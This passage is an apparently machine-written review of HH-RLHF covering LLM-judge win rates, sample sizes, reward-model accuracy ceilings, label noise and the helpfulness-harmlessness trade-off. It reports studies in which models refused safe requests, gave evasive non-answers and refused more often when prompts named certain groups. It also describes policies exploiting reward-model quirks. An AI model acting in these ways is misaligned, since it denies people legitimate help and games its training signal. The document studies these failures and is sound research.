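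Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, changed more of the protocol. Their method, PACMR-DPO, is meant for preference data with many wrong labels. It uses a small network to give suspicious pairs less weight. To train this network without verified labels, they translate prompts into Chinese and back, and train it to choose weights that lead the language model to prefer the same reply before and after translation.

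For the experiment, Qu and colleagues deliberately swapped the chosen and rejected replies in 20%, 30% or 40% of the HH-RLHF training pairs. They trained Llama-2-7B with several methods and had GPT-5.1 compare the replies on 800 test prompts. The opponent was ordinary DPO, trained on the same corrupted labels. GPT-5.1 judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted contradictory or invalid verdicts as ties. Besides the win rate, they report a win-score:

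$$\text{win-score} = 1 + \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{total comparisons}}$$

A method that always loses scores 0, one that always wins scores 2, and one that wins as often as it loses scores 1. With 40% of the labels swapped, the reported percentages correspond to these numbers of wins, ties and losses for the three best methods:

| Method | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate | Win-score |
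|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 331 | 315 | 154 | 41.4% | 1.221 |
| PACMR-DPO | 325 | 342 | 133 | 40.6% | 1.240 |
| Dr. DPO | 319 | 351 | 130 | 39.9% | 1.236 |

rDPO and Dr. DPO are older methods for noisy labels. By win rate, rDPO comes first. By win-score, PACMR-DPO does, because it loses less often. Its lead over Dr. DPO comes from a difference of only 3 in wins minus losses, out of 800 comparisons. The choice of score thus decides which method comes out on top, even though the three are practically level.

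Under the 2023 rules, with one verdict per pair in random order, PACMR-DPO would have had an expected win rate of 62%. When the judge's verdict changes with the order, a single verdict would be a win half the time. The expected win rate is therefore the share of wins plus half the share of ties, which is exactly half the win-score. The same verdicts give 40.6% if only wins count, 62% if ties count as half, and 1.24 as a win-score. A reader who compared the 40.6% with DPO's 51.5% in *β-DPO* might conclude that the 2026 method is worse, even though it beat its opponent by a wide margin.

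The ties are also evidence of how reliable a modern judge is. In the HH-RLHF results, they make up between 13% and 66% of comparisons, depending on the method and the share of swapped labels. Unless invalid answers were common, GPT-5.1 often changed its verdict when the replies changed places. This doesn't necessarily make it a poor judge, because many pairs of replies are probably almost identical, given that all the models in a comparison start from the same SFT model and generate text at temperature 0. But if the judge had seen each pair in only one order and had to pick a winner, these arbitrary verdicts would have counted as wins and losses.

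Judging each pair in both orders takes twice as many judgments but removes the noise caused by a judge's preference for one position. Random order keeps the noise but prevents it from favouring one method, while a fixed order allows both. Lu and colleagues' printed template lists the baseline as Response A and the tested reply as Response B. If they used that order throughout, any preference for a position would have shifted every win rate in their table.

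Win rates can be just as misleading when the opponent changes. PACMR-DPO won 65% of its comparisons when 20% of the labels were swapped and 74% when 30% were. The DPO model it was compared against had also learned from worse data, so the higher win rate doesn't mean that PACMR-DPO works better with more wrong labels.

| Paper | Judge | Question | Opponent | Verdicts per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
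| Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | More helpful | Chosen reply | One, random order |
| Lu and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | More helpful | SFT model | One |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-4o | More helpful and harmless, ignoring length and style | Chosen reply | One, random order |
| Qu and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | More helpful and harmless | DPO trained on the same corrupted labels | Two, one in each order |

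The Bradley-Terry model suggests a way to convert results from one protocol to another, since it turns win rates into score differences that can be added. In Xu, Hu and colleagues' experiment with Pythia-2.8B, the SFT model won 46.2% of comparisons with the chosen replies and DPO won 51.5%. From these rates, DPO should beat the SFT model about 55% of the time, but Lu and colleagues measured 74.5% for that comparison with the same base model and dataset. Differences in training, test prompts, reply length and judge could all contribute to the gap, and readers can't separate their effects using the published figures. Comparing methods across papers would require generating new replies from the trained models and grading them all with one protocol.

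### How many comparisons a small lead requires

Even a perfect judge sees only a sample of prompts. If a model's true win rate is $p$ and the judge compares $n$ pairs of replies, the measured rate has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction. For win rates near 50%, this gives:

| Comparisons | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points |
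| 256 | ±6.1 points |
| 800 | ±3.5 points |
| 2,700 | ±1.9 points |

With 256 prompts, a measured win rate of 53% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 47% to 59%. In Lu and colleagues' table, neither TDPO nor iterative DPO is clearly better than the SFT model. SamPO's 8-point lead over DPO is just large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 3-point difference between SamPO and the combination of DPO and SFT could plausibly be.

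Comparing two methods takes more data because both rates are uncertain. If each method has its own independent sample of $n$ comparisons and both rates are near 50%, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.5/n}$. For a lead of 3 points to equal 1.96 standard errors,

$$n = 0.5 \times \left(\frac{1.96}{0.03}\right)^2 \approx 2{,}100$$

comparisons for each method. Even then, an experiment would detect a true lead of 3 points only about half the time, because the measured lead is as likely to fall below 3 points as above it. To detect it 80% of the time takes about 4,400 comparisons per method. Larger leads need far fewer. About 340 per method are enough for a lead of 7.5 points, like that of Value Gradient Flow over DPO, to reach the 1.96 threshold.

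The HH-RLHF test set may be too small for such precision. It has 8,552 pairs, but the DPO paper's test uses only single-exchange dialogues. If these are about as common as in Gao and colleagues' version of the training data, there are only about 2,700 of them. Even if researchers judged them all, a win rate of 51.5%, which is typical for DPO with Pythia-2.8B, would have a 95% confidence interval of 49.6% to 53.4%, making it statistically indistinguishable from a draw with the chosen replies.

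Researchers can compare two methods more precisely with the same number of prompts by pairing the results prompt by prompt. If both methods answer the same prompts and face the same opposing replies, easy and hard prompts affect both equally, and only the prompts on which their verdicts differ contribute to the uncertainty. If the verdicts differ on 30% of prompts, a lead of 3 points reaches the 1.96 threshold with about 1,300 prompts. About 2,600 are enough to detect that lead 80% of the time, and the test set has just about that many. Most HH-RLHF papers already test their methods on the same prompts, so they could calculate this more precise interval without collecting more data.

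Testing on more prompts reduces only the error from sampling prompts. Training the same method twice with the data in a different random order produces somewhat different models, with different win rates, and a confidence interval based on the number of test prompts doesn't include this variation. Estimating it requires several training runs per method. With Pythia-2.8B, three runs of SFT and DPO take only about 50 chip-hours.

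## Reward models trained and tested on HH-RLHF

HH-RLHF also supports a simpler test that needs no judge or newly written replies. Researchers train a reward model on the training pairs and measure how often it ranks held-out pairs correctly. Random guessing would score 50%.

Two papers from 2024 indicate what accuracies to expect. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) uses ordinary reward models as a baseline for a method that needs fewer labels. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares reward models with the scores that DPO-trained models imply. Its HH-RLHF data has 115,000 pairs, about as many as the helpful part of the dataset.

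| Source | Reward model built on | Accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 68.0% |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 70.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | 71.1% |
| Lin and colleagues | Gemma-2B | 70.8% |
| Lin and colleagues | Gemma-7B | 71.7% |
| Lin and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 72.3% |

A model with 2 billion parameters does about as well as one with 13 billion. The two Mistral results are 4 points apart, so the model version, the choice of pairs and the training settings matter at least as much as size.

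### Why accuracy levels off near 70%

If a quarter of the labels were reversed at random, a reward model that always gave the better reply the higher score would have a measured accuracy of 75%. On the 8,552 test pairs, it would agree with the 6,414 correct labels and disagree with the 2,138 reversed ones.

The same noise also compresses the differences between imperfect models. If a model picks the better reply in a share $a$ of pairs and a share $e$ of the labels is reversed at random, its measured accuracy is

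$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

With $e = 0.25$, measured accuracy equals $0.25 + 0.5a$. A model that is right 90% of the time scores 70%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 65%, so any real improvement appears half as large.

The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers suggests that 25% is a realistic error rate for HH-RLHF. If two people each pick the better reply with probability $q$, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. This equals 63% when $q$ is about 0.755, so about a quarter of each person's labels would be wrong.

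*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the maximum accuracy on such test sets at 60% to 70% because annotators disagree. That figure is too low if it is simply the annotators' agreement rate, which a perfect model can exceed.

The formula also gives a rough ceiling for other preference data. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports how often crowdworkers agreed when they gave one overall preference and when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites an agreement figure for OpenAI's labelers.

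| Who agreed on what | Agreement | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, HH-RLHF | 63% | 75% |
| *Safe RLHF*, one overall preference | 61.7% | 74% |
| *Safe RLHF*, safety only | 66.5% | 79% |
| *Safe RLHF*, helpfulness only | 69.0% | 81% |
| OpenAI's labelers | 72.6% | 84% |

Some of the disagreement evidently comes from what annotators are asked, since people agree more often when they don't have to weigh helpfulness against safety themselves. But that doesn't explain the 63% agreement for HH-RLHF, whose workers judged only one of the two at a time.

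Disagreement between people could also produce a 75% ceiling, even if no labels were mistaken. If half the pairs had an obvious winner and people were evenly split on the other half, a perfect model would score $0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 50 = 75\%$. Correcting labels would reduce the noise from mistakes but not the noise from disagreement.

A reward model can be more reliable than the labels it was trained on, because random labeling mistakes partly cancel out over many examples. Bai and colleagues found that, on about 320 test pairs, their largest reward model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

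Mistakes that the workers share don't cancel out. Bai and colleagues noticed that workers often preferred replies containing links that didn't work. A reward model that learns to reward invented links will score higher on held-out pairs, because the same workers labeled those too. At one point, roughly 20 workers accounted for about 80% of the data. A model that learns their habits can exceed the 75% ceiling, which assumes purely random errors.

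### How many labels are wrong?

Wang and colleagues looked for wrong labels in HH-RLHF by training ten reward models on it, each with the data in a different order. For about 25% of the training pairs, the rejected reply's average score across the ten models was higher than the chosen reply's, even though the models had been trained on the opposite label.

In one such pair, someone asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen reply is "That's a tough one." and the rejected one is a paragraph of sensible advice. The average difference is −5.86, which under Bradley-Terry gives the chosen reply a 0.3% chance of being preferred. In another pair, someone wants help with a running routine, and both replies only ask what kind. The difference there is 0.0027, which gives the chosen reply a chance of about 50%.

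The ten models together fit about 75% of their own training labels, and some of the misfits could be the models' mistakes, so the 25% figure is not an independent estimate of the error rate. GPT-4's labels provide better evidence. Wang and colleagues sorted the validation pairs by average score difference into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 label them. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the original labels in the top group, 54.4% in the group near zero and 16.4% in the bottom group. At least at the extremes, then, GPT-4 mostly agreed with the reward models, even where they contradicted the crowdworkers.

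They also trained a new reward model on each tenth of the training data. The lowest two tenths produced models that did worse than guessing on the validation set, and reversing those labels made the data useful. The next two tenths produced models with about 50% accuracy. The remaining tenths all produced models that did better than guessing, although the top tenth did not produce the best one. Its pairs may be so easy that a model can get them right from superficial patterns.

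If one takes these groups literally, so that a fifth of the labels are wrong, a fifth are random and the rest are right, a perfect model would score $0.2 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 50 + 0.6 \times 100 = 70\%$. This is very close to what actual reward models achieve.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest estimate. In that paper, Cleanlab, a tool for finding likely label errors, flagged 39.0% of HH-RLHF, compared with 6.1% of UltraFeedback and 3.6% of HelpSteer. The 39.0% figure can't be the share of pairs with randomly reversed labels, because then no reward model could score above 61%.

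A likely explanation is that Pan and colleagues counted 321,600 individual replies rather than pairs. A chosen reply in HH-RLHF may be the better of two bad ones, so a classifier given only that reply could correctly label it bad. Only SHP, a collection of Reddit answers whose labels also come from comparisons, had a higher rate, at 47.8%.

Noisy pairs also affect the language model trained with the reward model. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) classifies HH-RLHF pairs as robust, ambiguous or non-robust. Reinforcement learning worked better with a reward model trained only on the robust pairs than with one trained on the full dataset.

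### HH-RLHF compared with three other datasets

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, asked what makes one preference dataset better than another for training reward models. They compared HH-RLHF with UltraFeedback, SafeRLHF and LMSYS, a set of human votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models. The reward models started from OPT-350M, TinyLlama-1B, Llama-2-7B and its chat version. Shen and colleagues dropped examples of more than 512 tokens and tested each reward model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on RewardBench, a benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning.

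Most of HH-RLHF adds little to held-out accuracy. Reward models reached over 95% of their final accuracy with 10% to 25% of the data, depending on the model. On SafeRLHF, reaching that level took at least half of the data. This measure makes early results look somewhat better than they are, because guessing scores 50%, which is 71% of a final accuracy of 70%. Even so, 95% of 70% is 66.5%, which is most of the way from 50% to 70%.

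Huang and colleagues' Llama 3 8B reward model reached only 56.9% accuracy when trained on 15% of the HH-RLHF labels, whereas Shen and colleagues' curves suggest that ordinary training on that share can reach about 66%. Huang and colleagues' method then had the model label the remaining pairs and train on the ones it was confident about, which raised accuracy to 68.6%. If the 66% estimate is right, much of this gain may come from the unusually low starting accuracy.

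More training data often didn't improve reward models' scores on RewardBench and sometimes lowered them. UltraFeedback was best for chat and SafeRLHF was best for safety at every dataset size tested. Shen and colleagues cite a case where 10,000 SafeRLHF examples outperformed 140,000 from HH-RLHF, presumably on safety.

Reward models trained on HH-RLHF scored highest on RewardBench's reasoning questions, even though the dataset consists of everyday conversations and provocations. Those questions cover code and mathematics, and Shen and colleagues say most of their models were too weak at them to show differences between datasets properly. The lead is therefore poor evidence that training on HH-RLHF helps with reasoning.

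**Label noise.** Shen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected replies in 30% of the training pairs and measured how much of the peak accuracy remained:

| Training data | OPT-350M | TinyLlama-1B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |

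Three of the four models lost the most accuracy on HH-RLHF. Llama-2-7B kept 78.9% of its peak accuracy, which would be only about 55% if the peak was around 70%. The exception is the chat model, which had seen some of the correct labels because Meta had already trained it on part of HH-RLHF.

Noise already in the labels would explain the pattern. If 25% of labels are wrong, swapping a random 30% of all labels corrects some and makes others wrong, leaving $0.25 \times 0.7 + 0.75 \times 0.3 = 40\%$ wrong. If 5% are wrong at the start, the same swap leaves 32% wrong. Shen and colleagues also suspect that HH-RLHF had more initial noise, because adding noise pushed the predictions of reward models trained on it towards 50% faster than with most other datasets.

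**Information content.** To measure how much the two replies in a pair differ, Shen and colleagues turned each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and computed the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. HH-RLHF had far more near-identical pairs than UltraFeedback, probably because closely related models wrote both replies. Training only on pairs with a similarity below 0.8 often helped the 350-million-parameter model, compared with training on a random sample of equal size, but made little difference to the larger models. Similar replies therefore don't fully explain the accuracy ceiling.

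### The scores implied by a DPO model

A DPO-trained model assigns scores through its own probabilities. These scores, known as its implicit reward, can replace an ordinary, or explicit, reward model. In theory, the two can represent the same preferences. Lin and colleagues tested whether they are equally accurate in practice.

They trained both kinds from the same three instruction-tuned models on HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena conversations or UltraFeedback. They then tested each one on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other preference datasets. These are the averages over three runs for the models trained on HH-RLHF:

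| Starting model | HH-RLHF, implicit | HH-RLHF, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 70.8% | 70.8% | 59.7% | 64.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 75.3% | 71.7% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.7% | 72.3% | 63.2% | 68.1% |

With Gemma-7B, the implicit reward is almost 4 points better than the explicit model on HH-RLHF but 2 points worse on other data, so a researcher who tested only on HH-RLHF would conclude that the implicit reward is better. Across all three training sets, the explicit model won 52% of the comparisons on familiar data and over 90% on unfamiliar data. The paper reports that the implicit reward drops by 3% on average, and by at most 7%, when the test data differ from the training data (distribution shift).

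The size of the gap on HH-RLHF is less certain than it appears in the table. Lin and colleagues also report Gemma-2B's accuracy on each of the five other datasets. Those figures average 60.6% for the implicit reward and 63.0% for the explicit one, a gap of 2.4 points instead of 4.4. The implicit reward was slightly more accurate on two of the five, WebGPT answers and summaries.

The five datasets also differ in how unfamiliar they are. Nectar takes some of its prompts from HH-RLHF, and the explicit Gemma-2B model had its best result there, at 68.9%.

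To separate the possible causes, Lin and colleagues changed only the prompts in one experiment, from Reddit posts to news articles, and only the source of the replies in another. The explicit model did better in both experiments. They suggest that the implicit reward depends on how well the model can write good replies, and that writing them may be harder to learn than telling them from bad ones.

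The difference also affected further training. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of iterative DPO with Gemma-2B, starting from UltraFeedback and labeling new replies with either the explicit or the implicit reward. Against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, the length-corrected win rate was 13.9% with the explicit reward and 11.1% with the implicit one. This supports using a separate reward model when DPO continues on new text. It doesn't show that ordinary DPO writes worse replies than PPO, because ordinary DPO never uses its implicit reward to label anything.

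Transfer *to* HH-RLHF is poor as well. Explicit Gemma-2B reward models trained on UltraFeedback and Arena scored 58.0% and 54.2% on it, although the UltraFeedback model scored 74.4% on Arena. A low score on HH-RLHF can simply mean that a reward model has learned different preferences from those of Anthropic's crowdworkers.

### When one dataset supplies everything

The familiarity problem gets worse when HH-RLHF supplies the preference pairs for training the reward model, the prompts for training the language model, and the prompts for the final test. If the same reward model also grades the final replies, the evaluation is circular.

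Suppose the crowdworkers tend to like replies that end with a friendly question. The reward model learns this, and PPO then teaches the language model to end every reply that way. The reward model gives these replies high scores on the test prompts, so the method appears to work. A method that exploits the reward model's quirks more thoroughly will appear to work even better. Held-out pairs don't reveal the problem, because the same workers preferred the friendly questions in those pairs too.

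Bai and colleagues split their data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, used one for reinforcement learning and graded the results with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. This method detects when a language model exploits quirks found in only one half of the data. But both halves come from the same workers, so it can't detect a bias toward friendly questions or broken links that both reward models share.

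Another option is to use a grader that wasn't trained on HH-RLHF. Huang and colleagues trained their reward models and ran PPO on the dataset, but had GPT-4 compare the final replies. This avoids the worst of the circularity, even if the test prompts still resemble the training prompts. Dong and colleagues used HH-RLHF only as part of a training mixture and tested their reward models on RewardBench. A Llama-2-13B reward model trained on HH-RLHF, SHP, UltraFeedback and summaries scored 96.4% on the benchmark's easier chat questions but only 55.0% on safety, a weakness that testing on held-out pairs from the same mixture could easily have hidden.

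### What reward-model benchmarks use

Lambert and colleagues included 6,192 pairs from the HH-RLHF helpful test set in RewardBench's Prior Sets section, along with three older test sets. They make up about 31% of the benchmark's pairs but less than 3% of the final score. Prior Sets counts half as much as each of the other four sections, and HH-RLHF is a quarter of it, so HH-RLHF's weight is $\frac{0.5}{4.5} \times \frac{1}{4} \approx 2.8\%$. Raising a model's accuracy on HH-RLHF by 10 points would add less than 0.3 points to its total.

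Lambert and colleagues gave Prior Sets less weight because the data is noisy and lacks a clearly defined task. In most other sections, the preferred reply is better for a reason one can check, such as its code working when the other reply's code has a bug. The leading model in the 2024 paper scored 97.3% on reasoning and 74.3% on Prior Sets. Some models with high scores on Prior Sets, such as UltraRM-13B, had also trained on the corresponding training data.

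*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, drops HH-RLHF. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions that people had put to chatbots. The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and questions with several correct answers. In most of the benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one good reply out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, which leaves more room to tell them apart.

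Some of these tests still use human preferences. In *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, Frick, Li and colleagues use 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena on replies by 20 leading models, along with 2,555 prompts whose answers can be checked. The votes have the same kind of ceiling as HH-RLHF, but they judge replies from much more recent models. Malik and colleagues also list specialized benchmarks for typing errors, other languages and agents that operate websites, none of which held-out HH-RLHF pairs can test.

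A reward model's score does not always predict how good the language model trained with it will be. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 replies, and the results had a 0.87 correlation with RewardBench 2 scores. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good language models, provided the reward model and the language model came from the same model family and their training prompts matched. Some top-scoring reward models from a different lineage barely improved the language model. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found that more accurate reward models led to better PPO results on HH-RLHF, but they compared far fewer reward models.

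## The helpfulness-harmlessness trade-off as a single-dataset conclusion

HH-RLHF has also influenced the belief, held by many researchers, that making a language model safer makes it less helpful. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) calls this trade-off "well documented", and *Useless but Safe?* (2026) describes a "fundamental tension" between safety and helpfulness. Both papers cite evidence from other sources, but one of the first measurements of the trade-off came from Anthropic's experiments with HH-RLHF. Part of the trade-off Anthropic measured resulted from how it had collected the data.

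### Where Anthropic reported the tension

Bai and colleagues trained reward models on sets of 42,000 comparisons, varying the mix from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%. A reward model trained on only one kind of data did much worse than guessing on the other kind.

A model that does worse than guessing must have learned a pattern that is reversed in the test data. One candidate is reply length, because chosen replies tend to be shorter than rejected ones only in the harmless part. A reward model that learned to prefer shorter replies there would often be wrong on the helpful part, as would one that gives evasive replies high scores.

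A model doesn't necessarily have to trade helpfulness against harmlessness, because the two parts of the dataset contain mostly different requests. It can be cautious when it recognizes an attempt to provoke it and forthcoming elsewhere. Bai and colleagues suggest that reward models trained on both parts do roughly this, and larger models did it better. Raising the weight of the harmless pairs tenfold lowered accuracy on the helpful pairs by 7.4% for a 13-million-parameter model, but by only 1.5% for a 52-billion-parameter one.

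The tension also appeared in the chat assistants. Early versions gave the same exaggerated reply to anything even slightly sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues blamed this partly on their data. A bare "I can't answer that" scores high on harmlessness and is much easier to learn than a useful answer. And because workers continued each red-teaming conversation from the more harmful reply, the data had few examples of a good assistant handling a harmful request after the first turn. The researchers wanted the assistant to act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining what is wrong with a request and trying to talk the person out of it. They partly fixed the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts, and they planned to have workers choose the best reply in future.

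### What the harmless labels reward

Chehbouni and colleagues examined the chosen replies in the harmless part of the dataset. They read 400 conversations to develop a set of categories, then labeled a random tenth of the 42,000 chosen conversations, about 4,200.

| Category | Share | What the assistant does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Refuses for safety reasons or explains what is wrong with the request | Calls an insult to old people unfair and offers to talk about it |
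| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Misunderstands, repeats the question, asks for more information or writes nonsense | Asked for perverse words, writes only a placeholder for one |
| Harmful | 43.7% | Complies or expresses a harmful opinion, though the other reply was worse | Asked about framing a homeless man for murder, asks whether the detective has homeless friends to choose from |

Of the chosen replies that were not harmful, 79% were harmless only because the assistant had failed to answer. The workers chose sensibly, since a useless reply is better than a dangerous one. But a model trained on these choices can learn that failing to answer is safe, and will then become less helpful because of the options the workers happened to have.

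With 4,200 conversations, random sampling error is at most about 1.5 percentage points. The labels are less certain, because the researchers did the labeling and only one of them labeled each conversation. When they labeled 400 conversations a second time, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.50. Given the category sizes, this means the two labels matched about 70% of the time. The totals barely changed, from 184 to 183 unhelpful, 162 to 170 harmful, and 54 to 60 acceptable. (The second set adds up to 413, so at least one number is wrong.) The overall shares are therefore more reliable than any single label, at least among members of one team.

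The definitions leave more room for doubt. None of the three categories fits an ordinary answer to an innocent question, and some workers asked such questions during red-teaming, such as whether time flows only forward. The "unhelpful" category also includes requests for more information, which are sometimes sensible. Other researchers could well get different shares, but they would have to disagree with a great many labels to find that most chosen replies are reasoned refusals.

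### What three small models learned

To see how these replies affect training, Chehbouni and colleagues ran SFT and DPO on GPT-2 large, Pythia-2.8B and OPT-2.7B, none of which had received extensive safety training. They trained each model on the helpful part alone, the full dataset, or a filtered version without prompts that mention any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young".

The test was XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that superficially resemble them. Each model wrote 25 replies to every prompt, and a program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry".

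| Model | Training data | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpful part | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| GPT-2 large | Full dataset | 61.24% | 33.74% |
| GPT-2 large | Filtered | 49.18% | 23.18% |
| Pythia-2.8B | Helpful part | 1.40% | 0.08% |
| Pythia-2.8B | Full dataset | 44.24% | 16.00% |
| Pythia-2.8B | Filtered | 39.34% | 17.17% |
| OPT-2.7B | Helpful part | 0.98% | 0.13% |
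| OPT-2.7B | Full dataset | 62.54% | 25.95% |
| OPT-2.7B | Filtered | 59.30% | 21.41% |

Adding the harmless part made every model refuse far more unsafe prompts and far more safe ones. Many of the refusals behind this apparent trade-off have little to do with caution. When asked how to terminate a contract, Pythia trained on the full dataset responds with an apology, a statement that it doesn't understand the question and a request to rephrase it. The word "sorry" appears in 20% of the replies from GPT-2 trained on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpful part alone. One would expect this from models that learned from the "unhelpful" replies.

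Phrase matching can't distinguish such failures from real refusals. It can also miss refusals that use none of the listed phrases, or count replies that apologize and then comply. A toxicity classifier doesn't depend on stock phrases. On prompts that invite toxic text, the chance that GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic reply in 25 attempts fell from 54% to 16% when the training data included the harmless part. The full dataset therefore reduces one kind of harm, although a reply like "I don't understand" would also count as non-toxic.

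The rates for safe prompts also overstate the problem for everyday use, because all the safe prompts in XSTest look dangerous. The models' small size may make the trade-off look worse too, since small reward models had the most trouble learning both helpfulness and harmlessness in Bai and colleagues' experiments.

The experiment did not train a model on a better set of harmless replies, which is its biggest gap. The results show that HH-RLHF produces a trade-off in these three models, but not that other data would avoid it. A direct test would keep the red-teaming prompts, replace the failed answers with reasoned refusals and repeat the training.

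### Different treatment of demographic groups

The harmless part mentions some groups much more often than the helpful part does. "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in red-teaming prompts, while "old", "young" and "American" are more common in requests for help. A model could learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of danger.

Chehbouni and colleagues tested this by inserting each of the 50 identity terms into 25 safe XSTest prompts about nonsensical forms of discrimination. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those with "hispanic", but only 30% with "young" and 20% with "older". The prompts were otherwise identical, so the differences must come from the terms.

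Some of these associations could come from GPT-2's original training, but HH-RLHF clearly contributes. Filtering out prompts with identity terms removed only about 4% of the training pairs, and models trained on the remaining data refused fewer safe prompts for nearly every group. The benefit was less consistent on the original XSTest, where Pythia refused slightly more safe prompts after filtering.

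When a model refuses a request because it names a group, the model becomes less helpful without making anyone safer. Chehbouni and colleagues object to papers that present such failures as a necessary trade-off for safety.

### What happened when Anthropic changed the labels

Anthropic's next project comes closer to the missing experiment. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) write in *Constitutional AI* that their earlier assistant was evasive because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. They kept human labels for helpfulness but replaced the human harmlessness labels with a language model's judgments, based on a short list of written principles. Before that step, they had a model criticize and rewrite its own harmful replies, then used the rewrites for SFT.

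The resulting 52-billion-parameter models were less harmful than models trained the earlier way at the same level of helpfulness. Their answers to harmful requests explained the objections instead of being evasive. A trade-off can remain under the new procedure, but its size evidently depends on how developers get their training data. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the SFT stage changed too.

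The evaluation had also changed. Crowdworkers comparing the new models were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. In a later Anthropic study, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), models that had become less helpful also scored worse on harmlessness, because workers were told to penalize evasiveness. Whether an evasive model scores well on harmlessness can therefore depend on the workers' instructions.

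### How a finding about the data became a general claim

Chehbouni and colleagues searched 100 papers that cite Anthropic's work for words such as "trade-off", "balance" and "tax". Half of the papers attributed the trade-off, or an "alignment tax", to safety itself rather than to oversimplified aims or poor data. Few papers mentioned Anthropic's explanation that its way of collecting data had contributed to the problem.

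The survey combines two different drawbacks. An alignment tax is a loss of general ability after training on preferences. Bai and colleagues found it mainly in small models, while their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on most standard tests after the training. The researchers warned that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

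Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, draw general conclusions about "alignment tension" from HH-RLHF alone. They chose the dataset because it is widely used, with over 28,000 downloads a month as of October 2026, and because it has separate helpful and harmless parts. They trained 54 reward models from the SmolLM2 and GPT-2 families on one part or both, and found that models trained on both often did worse than those trained on only one.

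Their results on XSTest can also support a more favorable reading. Each test item asks the reward model to choose between a refusal and an answer:

| Trained on | Correct when it should prefer a refusal | Correct when it should prefer an answer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless part | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52.2% |
| Helpful part | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51.4% |
| Both parts | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

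The specialists nearly always prefer a refusal or nearly always prefer an answer, so their averages are close to chance. Only the reward models trained on both parts distinguish the two kinds of request, though a specialist scores higher in each column. On a separate set of dangerous requests, however, the models trained on both parts preferred the refusal only 41.6% of the time.

Tanwar and Atanasova also found that about half of the neurons most active in the helpful specialists were among the most active in the harmless ones, compared with 30% expected by chance. Switching off these shared neurons in the models trained on both parts lowered accuracy by 10 points on safety tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. When they instead copied in the neurons' activity from one specialist or the other, the two tended to have opposite effects on safety tasks.

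This is good evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict inside small reward models trained on HH-RLHF. It doesn't show whether the conflict comes from the two aims themselves or from a dataset in which "harmless" often means "failed to answer". Repeating the experiment with larger models and data from another source would help separate these explanations.

### Conflicts that better data would not remove

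Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict to some extent whatever the dataset. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful but less safe than a refusal. Chehbouni and colleagues acknowledge this with a similar example.

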